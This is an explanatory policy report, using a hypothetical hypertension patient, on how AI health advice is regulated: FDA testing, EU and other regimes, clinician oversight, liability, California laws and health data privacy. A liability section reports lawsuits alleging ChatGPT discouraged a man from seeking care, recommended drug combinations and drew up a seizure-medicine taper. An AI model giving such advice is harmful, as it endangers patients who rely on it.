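Testers also need something to compare the answers with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. It would even consider using a language model to grade the answers, if that model is independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model.

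Lenz, a device regulation specialist, thinks the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary, even though a product's pass marks should come from those requirements. Before anyone can mark Ruth's app, someone has to decide how large a rise in Ruth's weekly average should lead it to suggest a call to the doctor. The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of the specific tasks a product has to perform.

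### Monitoring and foundation models

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and look for gradual changes in performance. Owens welcomed the attention to monitoring because, in her experience, vendors do not always make sure their products keep working well.

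A device maker may know little about the foundation model behind its product. The FDA therefore proposes master files, in which the model's developer could give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures and plans for updates. With permission, a device maker could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compared this to drug regulation, where the supplier of a gel capsule can disclose its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Filing would be voluntary, which weakens the proposal, and the FDA itself acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

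The device industry has resisted broad new monitoring duties. AdvaMed, its main lobby group, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, in comments reported by Healthcare Dive. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had argued after a 2024 advisory meeting that the agency's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways.

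Self-monitored data could make monitoring more informative. The *Patient-generated health data* page of DiMe, a digital medicine nonprofit, describes a policy brief that proposes using such data to track AI devices after release. The maker of Ruth's app could then use cuff readings from her and other users to see whether blood pressure fell or rose after particular kinds of advice. Without a comparison group, it would be hard to tell the app's effect from everything else that changed. DiMe thinks federal agencies can start without new legislation, but Lenz suspects that some of the FDA's own ideas for monitoring would need new powers.

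### Europe, Britain and South Korea

In the European Union, too, whether software is a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker intends. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. It has no exclusion like the American one for doctors' software. In 2017, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that checked patients' data for drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though its users were doctors.

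The regulation's Rule 11 then determines how strictly the software is regulated. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in Class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. Other medical software is in Class I.

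The main practical difference is between Class I, where makers generally certify their own software, and Class IIa, where an independent assessor called a notified body must examine the product. If the maker of Ruth's app intended it to monitor her hypertension, even telling her "your average rose" would probably put it in Class IIa. Advice on her dose could put it in a higher class.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member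 states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A simpler duty, to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, began in August 2026.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 so that more software could stay in the lower classes. It also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. Meanwhile, some older software that Rule 11 moved out of Class I has until the end of 2028 to comply, if it meets certain conditions.

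Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on older European directives, so manufacturers can certify much medical software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move some of this software into higher risk classes. It tightened the rules on monitoring and incident reports in June 2025, and that September it set up a national commission to advise on AI in healthcare.

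South Korea has instead written a middle category into law. Its Digital Medical Products Act took effect in January 2025, and its provisions on "digital medical and health support devices" followed a year later. These products measure or analyse body signals or habits to support health but are not medical devices. Their makers can voluntarily notify the regulator and seek a certificate of performance. The category resembles the "digital health screeners" that Oura wants in the United States, and it might suit Ruth's neighbour, who could choose an app with certified measurements. It would help less with advice on Ruth's dose, which would still have a medical purpose.

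### Cost, delay and outputs that nobody can test

Innolitics states the cost objection most bluntly, writing that premarket evidence "can bankrupt companies before they get to market". A company must pay for a premarket study before it has earned anything, whereas monitoring after launch continues as long as people use the product and can find failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics sells help with this work, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

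The trade depends on monitoring that detects harm. An independent clinician who reads a sample of Ruth's conversations can spot bad advice about her tablets, but the transcript will not show that Ruth fainted on the stairs the next day. The trade therefore looks reasonable for the first two messages in the table, where a mistake is usually minor and the maker can correct it. It looks much worse for the last two, because a dangerous message would be discovered through its effects on the first patients to receive it. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before and has been reluctant to go through with it.

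Delay is a problem for both sides. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. At that pace, formal policy on generative AI could take several more years, and the products are already in use. Uncertainty also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", because no company wants to be the test case. Strict rules could therefore leave patients with more unreviewed wellness apps and fewer tested devices. Supporters can reply that companies can avoid review only because the wellness category is so wide, but narrowing it would reopen the dispute the FDA has just settled with WHOOP.

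The comparison with doctors only partly answers the objection that testing every output is impossible. A doctor who handles a hard case well can usually handle an easier version of it, but a language model may fail when a patient rephrases the question. The FDA's tests of rewording and long conversations address this weakness, but they can cover only a sample of the possible wordings and conversations.

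A maker can also reduce the number of outputs that need testing by building the product around a fixed protocol, as UpDoc does. Testers can examine the protocol exhaustively, then focus on whether the model follows it and reports it correctly. However, this design makes the product narrower. A general chatbot that will discuss Ruth's tablets, her dinner and her dizziness in one conversation is hard to limit this way, and it is the kind of product that most people already use.

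## The case for keeping a clinician responsible

Even a system that passed every FDA test would sometimes give Ruth bad advice, and the people who tested it would not be there when it did. Under clinical oversight, a named health professional reviews the data or the advice and acts on it. Supporters want a licensed person to be accountable for what happens next, even if software can summarize a month of blood pressure readings faster than any doctor.

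### Why supporters want a named professional

Ruth's doctor may know things that are missing from her app. Her medicine list there may be out of date, or a painkiller that she never entered in her diary may have raised her blood pressure. The doctor can also examine her, check that the cuff fits and order a blood test. California law makes an appropriate examination a condition of prescribing, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The doctor can then change the prescription or send Ruth to hospital, while the app can only suggest these steps.

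The other half of the argument is about accountability. Under California law, only a licensed human being may practise medicine. The Medical Board of California takes this to mean that AI may not diagnose or treat patients, though doctors may use it as a tool. A doctor who is careless can lose her licence, a penalty that cannot apply to an app.

Clinical authors reach a similar position for different reasons. In *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that language models should for now work only under supervision. They found the models' general advice mostly sound but too imprecise for decisions about one person's treatment. A model might correctly explain why statins help but miss that patients who already have heart disease need a different intensity of treatment. The California Nurses Association's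 *Keep Health Care in Human Hands* (2026) argues that assessing a patient takes training, experience and professional accountability. The association is a union with an interest in protecting jobs, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Ordinary care is not a very high standard, however. Ferreira Santos and Dores cite registries in which more than 40 per cent of patients with established cardiovascular disease had uncontrolled blood pressure. They also report that doctors who hesitate to step up treatment do better with organised teams and regular monitoring than when care depends on one clinician's vigilance. Naming Ruth's doctor as responsible will therefore achieve little unless the clinic also decides who does what, and when.

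### What the duty contains

Staff at Stanford Medicine, an academic medical centre in California, tried to define clinicians' responsibilities for self-monitored data in general. *A sociotechnical approach to defining clinical responsibilities for patient-generated health data* (Griffin, Moyer and colleagues, 2025) describes three focus group sessions held between March and June 2022 with ten clinicians and six specialists in fields such as medical records, compliance and risk. In the first session, the clinicians discussed invented cases while the specialists listened. They swapped roles in the second, and in the third everyone commented on draft guidance. Between sessions, the researchers summarized the recordings and notes, then checked the themes with the participants.

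The guidance rests on four principles. A health system should:

- tell patients and staff how it will review and use the data before it accepts any;
- plan the staffing and procedures;
- make the technology work well for patients and care teams;
- consult records specialists about security, storage and retention.

The table sets the participants' more specific suggestions beside the decisions they leave to a clinic like Ruth's.

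| Question | What the Stanford staff suggested | What Ruth's clinic must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | Trained staff with enough support to monitor and respond | Whether a nurse, a pharmacist or her own doctor opens her readings |
| How soon must they look? | Agree a response time with patients; one clinician proposed weekly reviews of glucose trends | The number of hours or days |
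| Which readings trigger action? | Consider setting outlier values, then apply protocols and clinical judgement | The values themselves |
| Who covers nights and weekends? | Have a procedure for abnormal readings before accepting data as part of routine care | Who is on call, and whether that person can see her records |
| What goes in the record? | Data that informed a decision, contacts with the patient and her consent, kept for as long as other medical records (seven years) | Whether to keep the AI's messages too |
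| What does the clinic tell Ruth? | How staff use the data, that nobody watches in real time, and to call if a reading worries her | How to make this clear inside the app |

The study was not about AI and included no patients. The researchers chose participants for their expertise and availability at one health system, and nobody has tried the approach elsewhere. The study is good evidence of what a clinic has to decide, but it can't show that those decisions make patients safer.

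One participant told Griffin and colleagues that "patients and doctors often have different ideas of what is urgent." AI messages could increase that difference, because a personal comment every morning makes it easier for Ruth to assume that someone at the clinic is watching her readings.

### A reading of 190 over 115 on a Saturday night

Suppose Ruth's clinic supplies the system, and at ten on a Saturday night her cuff shows 190 over 115, far above her usual readings. How urgent this is depends partly on symptoms the cuff cannot detect, such as chest pain or trouble speaking. Someone, or some software, has to ask her about them and get her to measure again. What happens next depends on the form of oversight the clinic has chosen.

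With **approval of each message**, a clinician reads every message before Ruth receives it. This protects her well against a bad suggestion about her dose, provided the clinician reads carefully. On Saturday night it could be the worst arrangement, because a correct warning may sit in a queue until Monday. The clinic could pay for night cover, or let the system send an emergency text that clinicians approved in advance. Routine approvals would also take more than four hours of staff time a day at a clinic where 500 patients each get one daily message and each approval takes 30 seconds.

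If clinicians review only flagged cases, the system sends ordinary messages itself and alerts a clinician when a case meets set criteria. If a reading of 190 triggers an alert and a nurse is on call, Ruth may get a phone call within minutes. Much depends on the clinic's criteria. Clinicians in the Stanford groups preferred trends to single readings, partly because single readings are often unreliable. But six readings of 146 and one of 190 average only 152, so a rule based on the weekly average could miss Ruth's Saturday night reading. A rule based on single readings would catch it, but would also flag many patients who had just climbed the stairs. Blood pressure rules would also miss a patient with a normal reading whom the AI had wrongly told to ignore her dizziness, so the clinic would need to flag symptoms and advice about medicines as well. Stanford's risk and compliance specialists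 warned against relying on the monitoring system to escalate a medical need.

In a **periodic audit**, a clinician reads a sample of past conversations, perhaps once a month. This doesn't help Ruth on the night, when she has only the software. If the clinician samples one conversation in 50, hers has a 2 per cent chance of ever being read. But an audit can find errors that no rule was written to flag, and the clinic can then correct them for later patients.

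A clinic could combine the three by requiring approval for any change of medicine, having an on-call nurse respond to alarming readings and symptoms, and auditing the rest. This looks more sensible than any one form alone, but the clinic would have to pay the nurse to be on call on Saturdays. If Ruth had bought the app herself, none of these checks would apply, and nobody but Ruth would know about the reading.

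### Liability when a clinician is involved

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must generally show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and harmed her as a result. The Medical Board of California describes that standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful doctors ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The legal positions below are inferences from the negligence test, because courts have had little time to apply it to AI advice of this kind.

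If the AI wrongly suggests a higher dose and Ruth's doctor prescribes it without checking her kidney function, the doctor is probably liable, because a careful doctor would have checked. The doctor has a better defence if nobody could have spotted the error from what the software displayed. Ruth might then sue the software's maker. California law already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

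A maker of clinical software might still argue that the doctor should have caught the software's mistake. The California Legislature's *AB2575*, a bill from the 2025–26 session, proposed to limit that defence. Developers and deployers would not be able to escape liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of causation. Without such a rule, a company can more easily shift its own liability onto a named clinician.

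A doctor may also override advice that turns out to be right. Suppose the system urges a same-day appointment, the doctor decides that the patient can wait, and the patient has a stroke. Disagreeing with software is not negligent in itself, but the patient's lawyer would have a dated warning to show the jury. Doctors who fear this may start to accept doubtful suggestions, which would defeat the purpose of having a doctor review them. Pressure from employers could have the same effect. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described a bill that would forbid employers from punishing health workers solely for overriding the software or relying on it, while leaving the workers' duty to patients unchanged.

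If a clinician never opens the data, liability depends largely on what the clinic promised. Griffin and colleagues distinguished data that a care team requests from data that patients send unasked. If the clinic enrolled Ruth and told her that a nurse checks the readings every day, a week of unread readings is strong evidence of negligence. If Ruth sent a month of app messages to a doctor who never asked for them, her claim is weaker. The Stanford specialists thought it impossible to review, or be responsible for, every kind of data that patients might send. A court could still disagree if the doctor had seen that the data were there.

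### State laws on AI that speaks for a clinician

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year. California's laws are the most relevant to Ruth.

A 2024 law requires the patient's clinic to label AI-written messages about her clinical information and tell her how to reach a human, with some exceptions. It would apply most obviously to a message about her blood pressure, though she could not tell from the label whether anyone had checked the message.

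A second law, AB 489, has barred AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored it with a labour union. Licensing boards can take legal action against both developers and deployers, according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The AI Doctor Is Out*, reads the ban as covering letters after a name, phrases and design features that imply licensed oversight where there is none. An app that signed its messages "your care team" could violate the ban if no such team existed.

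AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), clinics and hospitals may not let AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. When AI informs a patient's care, they must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Reminders and help in finding information are exempt if they involve no professional judgement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. A companion law, SB 503, will require developers to tell clinics how they evaluated their systems and what the known risks are. A clinician would need this information before taking responsibility for the advice.

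AB 1979 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have required medical facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The California Hospital Association objected that the definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with AI and that hospitals could not enforce a duty to "ensure" independent judgement. The final version is easier to comply with, but it requires only that clinicians retain the ability to exercise judgement, which a tired doctor who approves 500 messages without reading them still has.

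Other states have focused on mental health and companionship. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with their users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies common themes, including disclosing that the user is talking to an AI and banning false claims about licensed services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the twelve cover only bots with human-like traits, so a plain morning message about blood pressure may fall outside them.

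These laws leave a gap. From January, Ruth's clinic in California could not let an AI change her dose by itself. AB 1979's ban on AI performing licensed functions applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices, but not to a company that sells her an app directly. AB 489 does apply to that company, but it prohibits impersonating a professional, so an app that called itself a machine and then told her to take two tablets might comply. Plaintiffs have begun to ask the courts the separate question of whether such an app would be practising medicine without a licence.

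### When there is no clinician to sue

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. His complaint closely resembles Ruth's case. Quartz (2026) reported that Winters had asked ChatGPT for months about symptoms including dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and to seek professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He had blood clots in both lungs and nearly died.

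A Florida pastor's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of negligence, breaches of consumer and privacy law, and the unauthorised practice of medicine, according to his lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. One of the lawyers said that ChatGPT had "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility". OpenAI responded that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

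Two other suits involve deaths. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleged that ChatGPT had recommended a combination of drugs to him. They rely partly on California's ban on AI that appears to give licensed medical advice, and they are asking a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. OpenAI replied that the conversations were with a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In the other suit, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures.

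These are all allegations, and they don't show how often such advice causes harm. But they show how much harder a lawsuit is when no clinician is involved. A patient suing her doctor can rely on a familiar duty and standard of care, while Winters first has to persuade a court that a software company owed him a similar duty, despite its disclaimers.

### The added work, and people who have no doctor

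Clinicians already have too little time. "It's a lot of extra work to review more and more data," one participant told Griffin and colleagues. Ferreira Santos and Dores name time pressure and staff shortages among the main obstacles to preventing heart disease. Requiring nurses to approve messages about salt intake could do more harm than good if it takes them away from sicker patients.

The best reply is that monitoring can be worth the work. Gorecki, Tatka and Osmola (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology*, cite pooled studies that link routine symptom monitoring in cancer patients to better survival and fewer emergency visits. They give a one-year mortality risk of 0.77, presumably relative to patients without such monitoring, and attribute the benefit largely to catching problems early. They also warn that interpreting the data in real time may add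 to clinicians' workload. Cancer patients in treatment are much sicker than Ruth, so she would probably benefit less. The result supports using clinicians' time for alarming readings and symptoms, but gives little reason to have them approve every message.

A harder objection to answer is that if every piece of personal advice needed a clinician, people without one would get none. In its analysis of the bill that became AB 1979, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee accepted that health apps may widen access to basic information, though it worried about their accuracy and lack of clinical oversight. Supporters of oversight can rightly point out that a person with no doctor also has nobody to notice when the app is wrong, but the realistic alternative for many of these people is a web search or nothing. For a man who has never had his blood pressure treated, an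 automated message urging him to get help for a reading of 190 may be the only warning he receives.

However, the responsible clinician need not be the patient's own doctor. California allows doctors to diagnose and treat patients remotely, even without a live conversation, if the care meets the usual standard. An app company could employ doctors to handle the flagged cases. Ruth would then have a licensed, accountable doctor, but not one who knew her history or could examine her that night. The company would also take on a duty of care that its competitors try to avoid with a disclaimer, so few companies are likely to do this unless legislators require it or plaintiffs like Winters start to win.

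## The case for rules that follow the data

A doctor employed by an app company would owe Ruth confidentiality as well as care. If no doctor is involved, the company may owe her little beyond what its privacy policy promises. Supporters of rules that follow the data would require everyone who holds her readings to protect them.

The main argument for rules that follow the data is that a disclosure does the same harm whoever makes it. If Ruth's employer finds out that her blood pressure is out of control, she is harmed just as much whether the information came from the clinic or the app. Strict rules for the clinic's copy of a reading also achieve little if another holder can sell its own copy.

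Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate health committee (HELP), took this view when he introduced a privacy bill in November 2025. He argued in the committee's *Chair Cassidy Introduces Bill to Protect Americans' Private Health Data* that smartwatches and health apps had created privacy concerns that did not exist between a patient and a doctor in an exam room.

In a chapter of Cohen, Kramer and colleagues' *Questions of Data Governance for Data from Digital Home Health Products* (2024), the legal scholar Barbara Evans writes that heart patients have worn Holter monitors, which record the heart's rhythm at home, for six decades without notable privacy incidents. She attributes this to the duty of confidentiality that everyone who handled the recordings owed the patient. The companies behind newer home devices often owe no such duty.

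However, Evans thinks home data may need stronger protection than clinic data, partly because the companies receiving them have no professional duties and partly because the readings are more often wrong. If a false reading leaked, people could believe that Ruth's neighbour has an illness she does not have. The more defensible version of this approach is therefore a common set of minimum rules for all holders, with extra duties for those that no profession regulates.

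### One reading, three holders

If Ruth's clinic supplied the system that received her Saturday night reading of 190 over 115, HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, protects the reading. According to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, HIPAA covers health insurers, most providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The clinic and its software supplier must limit many uses of the reading to the minimum necessary for the purpose.

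If Ruth bought the app herself, HIPAA generally doesn't protect the same reading from the same cuff. The law applies to covered organisations rather than to data, so it protects a heart-rate stream when a hospital's monitoring programme collects it (Digital Health Insights, 2026). OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires of such contractors, for Health in ChatGPT.

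If Ruth joins a trial run by a hospital, HIPAA usually covers the reading, but a technology company that recruits her through its own app may be subject only to research rules, consumer law and the promises in the consent form.

| | Her app | Her clinic | A trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US protection | Consumer law and the company's promises | HIPAA and the staff's duty of confidentiality | Research rules and the consent form, plus HIPAA if a hospital runs it |
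| Use without asking her again | Whatever she accepted, within those laws | Treatment, billing, running the clinic and various public purposes | What the protocol and consent form allow |
| Her right to a copy | No general federal right | Yes, including opinions and inferences about her | Often as for the clinic, but sometimes only after the trial |
| Her right to delete it | Depends on her state and the company | None under HIPAA | She can withdraw, but investigators may keep what they have |

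The clinic's column is worse on deletion, because Ruth can delete a chat but can't make her clinic delete a reading from her medical record. HIPAA also allows much more sharing than many patients expect. Evans counts 23 rules that permit disclosure without consent, for purposes such as tracking epidemics and monitoring the safety of medical products.

Coverage also does not guarantee security. A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims, exposed the health information of 190 million people. Greig (2026), in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*, reports that the Senate responded in autumn 2026 by passing a bill that would require minimum security standards, such as multifactor authentication, across private health care. The bill would still have to pass the House.

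Patients can also move data outside HIPAA's protection themselves. When Ruth connects her hospital's portal to an app, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy of her data but generally not the app's. In November 2026, the US health department updated the HIPAA privacy rule to give patients their records faster and set terms for sharing them with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Faster access is good for Ruth, but it will also give more clinical data to companies that HIPAA does not cover.

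### What US law adds for apps

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a breach rule for health apps not covered by HIPAA. It applies to products that can draw a person's health information from several sources and that manage it mainly for that person, which describes Ruth's app well. After a breach, the company must notify its users and the FTC. Since 2024 the rule has explicitly counted a company's own unauthorised disclosures as breaches, so a company that passes readings from its app to an advertiser without permission must also notify its users and the FTC.

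The FTC first enforced the breach rule in 2023, when it accused GoodRx, a prescription discount service, of sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google for advertising. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty. The agency can also pursue companies that break their privacy promises. But the breach rule doesn't limit what an app may collect, and a modest penalty years later may not deter a large company.

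Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers consumer health data held outside HIPAA, as Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* explains. A company must get consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide what the customer asked for. It must get separate consent to share them for other purposes and signed authorisation to sell them. Customers can have their data deleted and can sue. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a pregnancy deduced from someone's shopping. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the information in Health in ChatGPT may fall under both laws.

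If Ruth lives in California, where her clinic is, she has different protections. California gives consumers rights over sensitive personal information, and its medical confidentiality law treats some businesses whose apps store medical information as health providers. That law was written with information from doctors and insurers in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to a reading Ruth took herself. A patient using the same app in a state without such laws would depend mostly on the FTC.

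Cassidy's bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, would set a national minimum. The committee approved a heavily rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Under that version:

- companies could collect, use and keep only the health information reasonably necessary, with exceptions that include research overseen by an institutional review board;
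- they would need written authorisation, which the user could revoke, to sell, license or transfer the information or use it for marketing;
- they could not sell or transfer it to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar order;
- the health department would have to write binding rules on how much data companies may use to train, validate and run AI models, and review them at least every three years.

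The bill was eligible for a vote in the full Senate, but there was no sign of one by early December. If the Senate passed it, the House would have to pass it too. The health department would have 18 months after enactment to write the regulations, so even a law passed early in 2027 might not protect Ruth's readings until the second half of 2028.

Evans would regard simply extending HIPAA to app companies as a mistake. HIPAA can safely permit so much sharing because state laws and professional rules separately require doctors and hospitals to keep patients' information confidential. App companies would gain the same permissions without those duties. The rewritten bill partly avoids this problem by setting its own limits on collection and sale, although much would depend on what the regulations allowed.

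### The European approach

European law comes closer to rules that follow the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, health data are a "special category". Anyone who processes them needs both a general legal basis and one of a list of specific exceptions. If Ruth lived in France, her app would probably rely on her explicit consent, her clinic on the exception for care by professionals bound to secrecy, and the trial on consent or the exception for research. The same law would apply to all three. Each would have to tell her how it uses her data, collect no more than it needs, secure the reading and report serious breaches. She could ask each for a copy, and in some cases for deletion.

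The GDPR also has gaps. It lets member states set further conditions for health data, and Evans cites a 2021 report for the European Commission which found that national medical privacy laws allow many of the same disclosures without consent as HIPAA does. She also notes that Europeans can have trouble obtaining the inferences companies draw from their data. If Ruth lived in France, she could easily obtain her readings but might struggle to see a hidden score that the app had calculated from them. HIPAA's right to a copy is stronger for such inferences.

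The EU's Data Act deals with the separate problem of getting data out of devices. In the same volume as Evans, Charles Duan and Christopher Morten write that device makers in the United States often keep readings in their own cloud services and need not give patients a copy. Some people with sleep apnoea have had to break through technical locks to get their own sleep data. The father of a girl with type 1 diabetes told Congress that poor access to data made it harder for her to manage the disease.

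Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has let users of connected products obtain the data they generate, free of charge, and have the manufacturer pass the data to another company. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access, where relevant and technically feasible. Many small manufacturers are exempt. The right covers raw and lightly processed data, such as readings from a blood pressure cuff, but not a proprietary sleep score.

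A company that receives Ruth's readings this way takes on duties with them. It may use the readings only for the purposes she agreed to and must erase them when it no longer needs them. Apple, Google and other companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers" cannot receive data this way.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation covering both the use of health data in care and its reuse for other purposes, has been in force since 26 March 2025, but most of its practical provisions apply later. From March 2029 at the earliest, a wellness app whose maker claims that it works with electronic health record systems will need a label showing that it meets common requirements. Ruth would decide which of her readings, if any, went from the app to her record.

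Reuse of most kinds of health data, including data from wellness apps, also begins in March 2029. Researchers and companies will apply to a public body for a permit and analyse the data, with names removed, in a secure environment. Permitted purposes include research and training AI for health care. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for job or insurance decisions that harm people. It does not require each person's consent, but people can opt out.

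Health in ChatGPT has not yet operated under these rules. The original waiting list excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, and the July launch was for US users only.

### What users agree to

American users depend much more on company promises, and OpenAI changed its promise about training during 2026. In January, OpenAI wrote that it did not use conversations in the separate health space to train its foundation models. In July, when connected data became available throughout ChatGPT, it extended the promise to any conversation that used such data, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose".

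The OpenAI privacy notice of 19 November is weaker, because whether the company can use these conversations to improve its models now depends on the user's settings. If Ruth asks about her week and the chatbot replies that her average has risen from 137 to 146, that conversation contains her blood pressure. In July OpenAI could not train on it whatever her settings were, but since November she has had to make sure that model improvement is off to prevent this.

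The promise about advertising has also narrowed. In July it covered the connected data and conversations that used that data, but the November notice mentions only the synced data. The notice does not distinguish between old and new conversations. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, and it encrypts connected health information more heavily than ordinary chats.

The US veterans' health service asks for broader consent. Veterans can use its Share My Health Data app to send in readings from watches, blood pressure cuffs and glucose sensors. *Developing Infrastructure to Realize the Value of Patient-Generated Health Data*, by Newton, Shah and colleagues, describes the licence and data collection agreement they must first accept. The agreement lets the service store whatever veterans choose to share and use it for clinical care, population health, quality improvement and research.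 By 2025 the service held more than 130 million observations from over 25,000 patients, each linked to a patient's identity so that staff could combine it with other records. Clinicians do not typically monitor these readings, as the app warns users, and they need not act on them unless the patient's care plan requires it.

A veteran agrees to more than an OpenAI user does, since the agreement includes research from the start, but the veteran is better protected in one important respect. OpenAI's July promise lasted less than four months, while the veteran's service is subject to HIPAA and the federal Privacy Act and cannot remove those duties by rewriting its agreement.

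### If consent is rarely informed

Both agreements assume that people know what they are accepting. Evans cites a survey in which 97 per cent of Americans recalled being asked to agree to a privacy policy, but only 9 per cent said they always read it. She compares consent to the dummy thermostats in some American offices, which keep workers content but are not connected to the heating.

Wearables make informed consent even harder, because many have no screen that could display complex terms and they collect data continuously in the background. Paula Pizzotti, a privacy manager at a Canadian health authority, made this point in an opinion article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and described consent on such devices as largely symbolic.

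Careful reading gives a patient only limited protection. If enough people like Ruth share their blood pressure readings, a company may be able to estimate hers from her age, weight and shopping, even though she has shared none. Evans adds that this gets easier as researchers succeed in making their results apply to everyone.

This objection is strong against laws that rely on consent alone but weaker against rules that follow the data, which can forbid a use even if the user consented to it, as the European Health Data Space does with advertising. Evans would have states make home health companies "information fiduciaries", with duties of trust towards the people whose data they hold. Pizzotti would shift the burden to institutions, which would have to collect less data and build privacy into their products. Consent would still matter for real choices, such as whether to join a study.

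### Sending the AI less

Software can enforce data minimisation, the practice of collecting and disclosing no more than a purpose requires, so it need not depend on a company's restraint. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes such software, a broker between a person's wearable data and any AI system that would use them. Its developers, who work at the company Sports Vision AI, tested it in November 2026.

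When the AI system asks a question, a separate language model turns it into a structured query. This planning model sees the question and a list of available measures, but never the person's stored data. Ordinary code then checks the query against the permission that the user has given to that particular system for that particular purpose. A scheduling assistant, for instance, might have permission to know about sleep but not weight. More code calculates the answer and releases it at the coarsest of four levels that will do:

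- a flag, such as whether a value crossed a threshold;
- a bucket, such as "moderately above usual";
- the values themselves;
- the raw data.

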